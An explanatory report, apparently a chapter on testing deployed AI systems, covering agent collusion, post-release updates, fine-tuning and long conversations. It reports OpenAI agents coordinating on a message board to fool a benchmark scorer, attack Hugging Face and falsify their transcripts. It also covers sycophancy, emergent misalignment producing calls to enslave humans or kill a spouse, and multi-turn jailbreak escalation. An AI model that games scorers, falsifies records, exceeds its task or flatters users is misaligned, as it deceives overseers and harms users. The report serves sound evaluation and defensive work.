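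A load test has to measure the safeguards as well as speed. The retailer could send the chatbot thousands of messages at once, plant personal data in some of them, and count how many of those the scanner misses as traffic rises.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Copies of an AI agent can affect one another more directly if they can communicate. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

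The incident began during a test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to attempt ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all had access to a shared service for installing software. Flaws in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks often looked for ways to cheat. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents on the shared service. One agent set up a message board there on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined.

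By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored their work. One agent became a coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

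The attack grew out of this project and involved about 700 agents. Their written reasoning indicates that they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked, which they expected to find in Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never turned that check on.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90 per cent soon joined in, and their reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. The rare-failure formula assumes that failures are independent, but these were not. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 1 per cent chance of attacking, about 12 would be expected to do so. When agents can recruit one another, one agent's discovery raises the chance that the rest will act on it.

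The number of possible contacts also grows faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. A shared board connects every pair without separate channels.

The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but they spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, because that was outside their scope.

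Agents had also falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, using a method they had developed and shared on the board. The falsifications that the investigators found were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed others. Testers who rely on an agent's own transcript therefore need a separate record that the agent cannot change.

### What a test of one agent could have shown

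Testers could have found several warning signs by giving a single agent an impossible task and watching whether it tried to cheat, went beyond its instructions or tried to alter the record. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, so a few dozen trials might have been enough to notice the tendency.

Testing one agent alone could not have shown what the agents did for one another. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own scores. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent working alone has no group to help, and what it learns is lost when its run ends unless it has somewhere to leave a message.

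Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. However, they say it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without further experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

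OpenAI could have checked the isolation without a model, by having engineers try to pass a message from one agent's environment to another. To study the agents' behaviour, it could have run groups of 2, 10 and 100 with the same shared services as the full test. But small groups might have missed the problem, because only one agent had to start the main board. If one agent in 5,000 would do so, a trial with 100 agents has only a 2 per cent chance of including one.

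Testers can avoid this problem by setting up a message board themselves, filling it with prewritten messages about an attack and letting a single agent find it. The 90 per cent figure comes from agents that had already spent hours on the board, so a newcomer might be less willing to join the attack. Even if only one newcomer in five joined, there would be an 89 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once in ten trials.

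## Changes after release: an update to GPT-4o and fine-tuning by customers

Waymo traced its cars' trouble with stopped school buses to a software release newer than the versions in its earlier tests. A test result applies to a later version of a system only if nothing that changed in between affects the behaviour in question. This is easy to forget when many versions share one name.

Four parts of the retailer's chatbot can change. The examples here are invented.

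| Part | What it does | Example of a change | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any input | Further training makes the model friendlier | Provider, or the retailer through fine-tuning |
| Prompt | Gives standing instructions for every conversation | A new line tells the chatbot to apologise first | Retailer |
| Tools and documents | Let the chatbot look things up and act | The chatbot gains access to order histories | Retailer |
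| Serving software | Runs the model and carries messages to and from it | A new program shares out requests among servers | Provider or a cloud company |

The retailer knows about its own changes but learns of the provider's only if the provider announces them. The provider may consider an adjustment to the serving software too routine to announce.

A quick check after a model update is to send the same 2,000 policy questions to the old and new versions and read only the replies that differ in substance. This finds new mistakes with little effort, but only on subjects the questions cover, a limit OpenAI encountered in 2025.

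### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. The company explained what had happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the longer post, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

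The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

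The cause was how OpenAI had trained the new version. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also used fresher data and changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user).

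Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

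OpenAI had checked the combined model in several ways before release:

- The offline tests, which use prepared prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the release process.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
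- In the user trial, an A/B test that compares versions by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

A few people were uneasy about the update, but the numbers were good, and OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as "the wrong call".

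The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes a description of sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". A model that has learned to do this will do well in a trial where people choose the reply they prefer. Even with a hundred times as many users, the trial would probably have given the same wrong result. It was also poor at detecting slow harm, since people may enjoy flattery today and regret the decision it encouraged a month later. In its shorter post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

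Expert unease about an update is a reason to test it further, but it should not always block a release. If each of ten testers has a 20 per cent chance of disliking the feel of a good update, at least one of them will complain about 89 per cent of good updates. OpenAI could have tested the complaint by asking the uneasy testers for fifty prompts that showed the problem, running them on the old and new versions, and having other people compare the replies without knowing which version had produced each one. This would have taken days at most.

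OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It conceded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use would continue to reveal problems.

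All of this comes from the company. It did not publish the size of the user trial or the rate of flattery before and after the update. It also did not report retraining the model without the feedback signal to see whether the flattery went away. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

### Faults in Anthropic's serving software

Replies can also get worse while the weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded the replies of its Claude models, as the company described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

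One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8 per cent at first, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, unintentionally increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August.

A separate misconfiguration, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and obvious syntax errors into code. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word. This exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and the system sometimes failed to consider the most likely word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying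 problem.

Anthropic published shares of affected requests only for the routing error. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one error after about 44 requests. The real errors were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

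The chance of finding the routing error also depended on which service a tester used. On Google's cloud service, the error affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests, so a tester who sent 10,000 requests there would have had at most a 4 per cent chance of encountering it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, but only 60 per cent of the questions that are misrouted. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points. The standard error of the score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If 16 per cent were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which is noticeable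 but easy to dismiss after a single run.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began investigating in late August. On 12 September, it announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

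Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. Testing the live service is necessary to detect a fault like the routing error, because test questions sent to a correctly configured server will never reveal it. The retailer could similarly send its chatbot a few hundred known questions every day through the same channel its customers use. It could then compare a bad day with a record of normal variation, even if the provider had announced nothing.

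### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Customers change models too. The retailer, for example, might fine-tune its model by training it further on past support conversations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the provider's safety results come from a different model than the one the customer is using.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Some of its experiments fine-tuned the models on deliberately harmful data. The more surprising ones used public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a customer might use to make a model more helpful.

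The researchers gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after the training, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibited. Another model, GPT-4, scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The rates here are the shares of replies that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
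| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, this means harmful replies rose from about 18 to about 105. The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Results were consistently worse for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average over all 11 categories would understate the problem in those areas.

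Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse. They also tried to repair the damage by mixing examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data. The harmful rate was 21.8 per cent with 250 such examples, 19.7 with 500 and 22.1 with 1,000. All three are lower than the 31.8 per cent without those examples, but far above the original 5.5.

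These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates were also measured on deliberately harmful requests, and a shop's customers seldom ask for malware. But the retailer can easily miss this sort of damage. Its own tests cover returns and refunds, and fine-tuning has probably improved those answers. To notice the damage, the retailer would have to repeat a set of safety questions that it has no reason to ask in its ordinary work.

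### Emergent misalignment

A refusal test would still miss a stranger effect, which Betley and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of code that had security vulnerabilities and came with no warning to the user, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. All the examples were about programming.

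The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80 per cent of the time, as intended. It also gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested having him killed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports that the rate of bad answers was 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. It also reports Betley's view that stronger models generalise better, including from bad behaviour.

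Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They defined misalignment as showing malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and tested it on 44 questions from Betley's team. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the training data.

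Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already contains something like a set of characters, learned from the enormous variety of text in its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers would strengthen the villainous characters, which then affect the model's answers on every subject. To test this, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the behaviour change.

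Later work supports the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening single patterns. They traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Earlier studies had identified the persona in models that were already misaligned, so it might merely have described the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona before the fine-tuning that misaligns the model, so the persona can be a cause.

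The explanation is incomplete because it does not by itself predict which answers will go wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions, and that the original model's internal response to a question could help predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. If this finding holds up, a developer might be able to identify vulnerable subjects before a customer starts training.

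Customers rarely train a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers, and several results about fine-tuning are reassuring. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation, and only one showed a significant effect, at 18 per cent, give or take 8. Wang and colleagues found that data written by real people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. They also reversed the effect of training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples.

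Small models can become misaligned too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open-weight model, gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice, although more than 95 per cent of the original model's answers were aligned. This conflicts with the view of Josep Curto, an outside expert quoted by Pulzo, that small models hardly change. The training data may matter more than size here, since Wang and colleagues also found that wrong advice had a larger effect than insecure code. Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable because the researchers used different questions and scoring rules.

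The retailer's main danger is a carelessly assembled dataset. Its old support conversations probably include staff who misstated the returns policy or dismissed a complaint. Existing evidence suggests that a few such examples among many good ones would not make the chatbot malicious, but nobody has tested this retailer's data.

The test takes little effort. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests, so the retailer needs open-ended questions as well as the harmful requests that Qi's team used. If a fine-tuned model gives a bad answer 20 per cent of the time, 44 questions will almost certainly reveal the problem. If the rate is 1 per cent, the chance of finding it falls to 36 per cent, so the retailer would need to ask each question several times. The questions should cover a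 wide range of topics, because in OLMo 3 7B the problem was most frequent on questions about safety and harm but also appeared in everyday advice about relationships.

### Testing the worst case before release

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can test the results, but the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn who has changed it or how. In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers tried to test the effects of such changes in advance by acting as attackers.

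Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model, to make it as capable of harm as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how capable it had become. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that figure is of little use once someone has trained the model not to refuse. The study assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

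To judge the scores, the researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3, a closed model, to be below that level, so comparing the altered model with it helped show how dangerous the altered model was. Anyone could already download the open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so the comparison with them helped show how much releasing the altered model would add to what attackers already had.

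In biology, the altered model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other tests. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

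Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The study could have erred in either direction. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, and a better attacker might have got more out of the model. Some differences between models were within the margin of error. The researchers also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they considered similar in ability to the released one, so even this study relied on results carrying over from one version to another.

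Comparing a model with existing ones also becomes less informative over time. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17, while METR's tally was eight. METR considered five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for a High rating, partially addressed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. Without those thresholds, outsiders can check that the altered model scored below o3, but not how close it came to High.

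METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea or examine attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which somebody else can misuse.

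### Can anyone test every adaptation?

Nobody can test every change, because customers can fine-tune on any number of datasets and changes can interact. Ten optional changes to a system allow 1,024 combinations. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o contained several changes that had each looked good separately.

Users only encounter the versions that someone deploys, though the objection holds for possible versions. If the retailer changes its chatbot forty times a year, it has forty versions to test, and software can run most of the test questions. The provider can also share the work with the retailer by testing its own updates while the retailer tests its prompts and tools. A provider that fine-tunes models on its own servers can run the same safety questions on every customer's model before it goes live.

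Full testing after every change would still be too slow, so teams have to decide which changes to test fully. They can set retest triggers in advance, and makers of some medical software can agree with a regulator beforehand on planned changes and the tests for them. But the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, and Anthropic regarded its load-balancing change as routine. A short standard test after every change is therefore better than a long test only after changes that look important. Monitoring then has to catch what the short test misses, as it did at OpenAI within three days.

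Open-weight models remain the hardest to test. In a worst-case study, a developer tests one version that is meant to be more dangerous than the thousands of unknown versions other people make. This works for capabilities such as skill in biology, where the developer can look for an upper limit. It is less suited to accidents, because testing a model trained for maximum skill in biology reveals little about what happens when a retailer trains the same model on badly answered support tickets.

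A developer could estimate the risk of such accidents by collecting 30 datasets of the kind that customers use, fine-tuning its model on each, and repeating its safety tests each time. If none of the 30 caused a serious loss of safety, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the share of similar datasets that do. This bound is loose, and it would not cover METR's biology start-up, whose data are very different from a shop's.

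## Long use: extended conversations and agents that run for days

A system that nobody has changed can still fail because a conversation or task runs longer than any test did. The retailer's matrix had no evidence for conversations of more than ten messages, yet a dispute about a lost parcel can run to two hundred. Companies also use agents that work for hours or days with little supervision. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user with a question would.

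### Why behaviour changes with length

Before each reply, a language model processes its context, which is all the text it has to work from: its instructions, the earlier messages and whatever its tools have returned. If the retailer's instructions take up 500 words and an average message 100, the instructions make up 83 per cent of the context when a customer first writes, but only about 2 per cent after 200 messages. The model still has them, but much more text now also influences its next reply, including the customer's repeated demands and the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the context outgrows the model's limit, the software has to cut or summarise the oldest part, which can remove something agreed at the start, such as a promise to send a photograph.

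Mistakes stay in the context too. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer at message 10 that a parcel was insured, it may calculate compensation on that basis at message 40. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) lists this kind of error propagation among the main problems of multi-turn conversation.

Agents can also keep trying when they meet an obstacle. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle has one chance to do something unwanted there. If it tries 60 ways around the obstacle, and each has a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 70 per cent. The same persistence that helps an agent get past a bug is dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard.

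The formula for rare failures shows how small risks add up over a long task. A step is one action by the agent, such as running a command or sending an email. If every step independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step in 500 is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. The middle column of this table gives the chance for other task lengths. The last column gives it for a hypothetical agent whose risk is 1 in 100,000 at the first step and rises by another 1 in 100,000 with each step, reaching 1 in 1,000 at step 100.

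| Length of task | Constant risk per step | Rising risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1% | 0.05% |
| 100 steps | 10% | 5% |
| 500 steps | 39% | 71% |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 99% |

In a test of 10 or 100 steps, the agent with rising risk looks safer than the other one, but at 500 steps it is much more dangerous. A short test can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order, and repeating it will only make testers more confident in that ranking.

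Dependence between steps can also make failures cluster. Suppose one task in ten contains an obstacle that leads the agent to misbehave, giving each step in that task a 1-in-100 chance of harm, and the other nine tasks carry no risk. The average risk per step is still 1 in 1,000, but only about 10 per cent of 500-step tasks now go wrong, instead of the 39 per cent that would if every step carried the same independent risk. The tasks that go wrong contain about five harmful steps each. A team that reports only the average risk per step cannot tell clustered failures from evenly spread ones, and the two need different remedies.

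One setback can change an agent's behaviour for hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a test in which Vals AI, a company that tests models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the building game Minecraft for 141 hours. Astra got further than any earlier system, but after an exploding monster destroyed its most valuable items, it spent several hours doing little except growing potatoes. In one log entry, it noted that a tall green shape ahead was sugarcane, not another such monster. This was one run of one game, and the cause of the behaviour is uncertain, but it shows why testers can't estimate performance over 141 hours by multiplying the results of one good hour.

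For the same reason, many short runs are a poor replacement for a long one. By the 3/n rule, testers need 3,000 hours without serious harm to show that an agent causes it no more than once in 1,000 hours. A hundred agents could reach that total by running for 30 hours each, but testers would still have no evidence about how an agent behaves after 30 hours.

### Safeguards that weaken during a conversation

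On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a problem of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company said that the assistant's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

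OpenAI had little to gain from admitting this, so the statement is good evidence that the problem existed. But it doesn't show how common the problem was, because OpenAI did not publish a failure rate. OpenAI also did not say at what length the safeguards began to weaken, which a tester would need to know to decide whether a test conversation should run for 20 messages or more than 500.

Averages over all conversations could easily hide safeguard failures in long ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is very long, and the safeguards fail in 10 per cent of those, the overall failure rate rises by only 1 in 10,000. The people in those conversations may also be unusually vulnerable, since someone in a crisis has more reason than most to keep writing. Developers therefore need to report results separately by conversation length.

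In its statement, OpenAI also mentioned a harder case, where someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. A test that treats each conversation separately cannot cover this, however long the conversations are. The tester has to decide what the system should retain between chats, then check the later chat against that decision.

OpenAI has since changed its models more than once. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described an update made with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts, and claimed that it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI also claimed that the updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. If that figure is a share of whole conversations,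 up to one in twenty of these conversations could still go wrong.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May 2026, meant to help the model notice risk that emerges over time. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that the company has also worked on evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The litigation gives OpenAI a strong reason to improve these tests, and also a reason to be careful about what it publishes from them.

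### What happens when a request arrives in pieces

Controlled experiments can show an effect of conversation more clearly than a company's general statement. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions that models normally receive in one message into several messages. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the melting is the last of five pieces of information. A model that answers before receiving it will give 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

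The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, with 90 to 120 split instructions for each task. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models scored 65 per cent on average, compared with 90 per cent when they received the whole instruction at once. The paper also gives an average drop of 39 per cent, presumably averaged in a different way, since these two scores imply a drop of only 28 per cent. The drop is more striking because the models could make several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

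Laban and Hayashi separated the loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs of a task, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell only slightly, while unreliability rose a lot. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong. A single run could therefore give a good result by luck, so testers need to repeat each conversation many times.

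Unlike real users, the simulated ones always supplied everything the model needed and rarely wandered off the subject, so Laban and Hayashi think the real loss is probably larger. But a real person might also point out that the 3-hour answer ignores the melting, which would help the model recover. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2 per cent of them.

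A bigger limit for understanding long conversations is that performance dropped even in two-message ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models handled incomplete requests badly, but weaker evidence about what happens at message 200. It also used models from early 2025 or before, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models are able to solve these tasks but fail because they misjudge what the user intends. They report that a method based on this idea substantially reduced the loss in performance across a range of models. If they are right, developers should work on how a system interprets users, and a more capable model will not necessarily solve the problem. Whichever explanation is correct, an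 evaluation that puts the whole request into one message will miss the failure.

Laban and Hayashi found that most earlier multi-turn tests were episodic, with each message posing a subtask that testers could mark separately, and that such tests overestimated performance. For the retailer, an episodic test might ask about delivery times, then opening hours, then gift cards. In a real dispute, the customer might mention at message 3 that the parcel was a present, at message 12 that it went to an old address and at message 30 that a neighbour has it. The chatbot has to combine all of this to decide who should pay. A matrix entry that records only "multi-turn test: passed" does not show whether the test required this.

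### Gradual escalation

Some users spread a request over several messages on purpose. Cisco researchers Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Single-message attacks succeeded 2 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over several messages, the range was 8 to 88 per cent. They concluded that a model's single-message result does not reliably predict its result in a conversation. The retailer should therefore be wary of choosing a model for its refund agent based on single-message scores.

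Anthropic made a similar point in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a set of recommendations based on its own experience. Caroline Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Because the post offers advice rather than experimental results, it is better evidence of what an experienced developer considers good practice than of how often models fail in this way.

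Business Standard describes an example in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless alone, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

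This scoring rule is sensible because one dangerous answer can do harm even if the other nineteen are good. But it also makes scores depend heavily on the length of the conversation. If 99 per cent of a model's replies are acceptable, and failures are independent, the model passes 95 per cent of five-reply conversations but only 82 per cent of twenty-reply ones. A company that shortened its test conversations would appear to have made its model safer. Results are comparable only if the conversations have the same length, or if testers also report when each failure happened.

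The grader, usually another model, also needs checking. Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that an automated judge may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. Long conversations are probably harder to judge, because the judge has to find one bad reply among many and understand how its meaning depends on the earlier ones. The retailer could compare the judge's verdicts with its staff's on 50 long conversations that the staff have already marked.

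Anthropic wants safety tests to measure whether a reply makes harm more or less likely. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but by Anthropic's standard, declining to engage with someone in crisis can be a failure. A conversation test therefore needs cases in which the right response is to keep helping, such as when a customer sends angry but entirely justified messages about a refund.

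Long tests cost more than short ones, so developers tend to run fewer. In guidance on evaluations of user wellbeing, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 100 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for 1,000 single questions. The smaller sample is understandable, but developers already know less about long use than about short exchanges.

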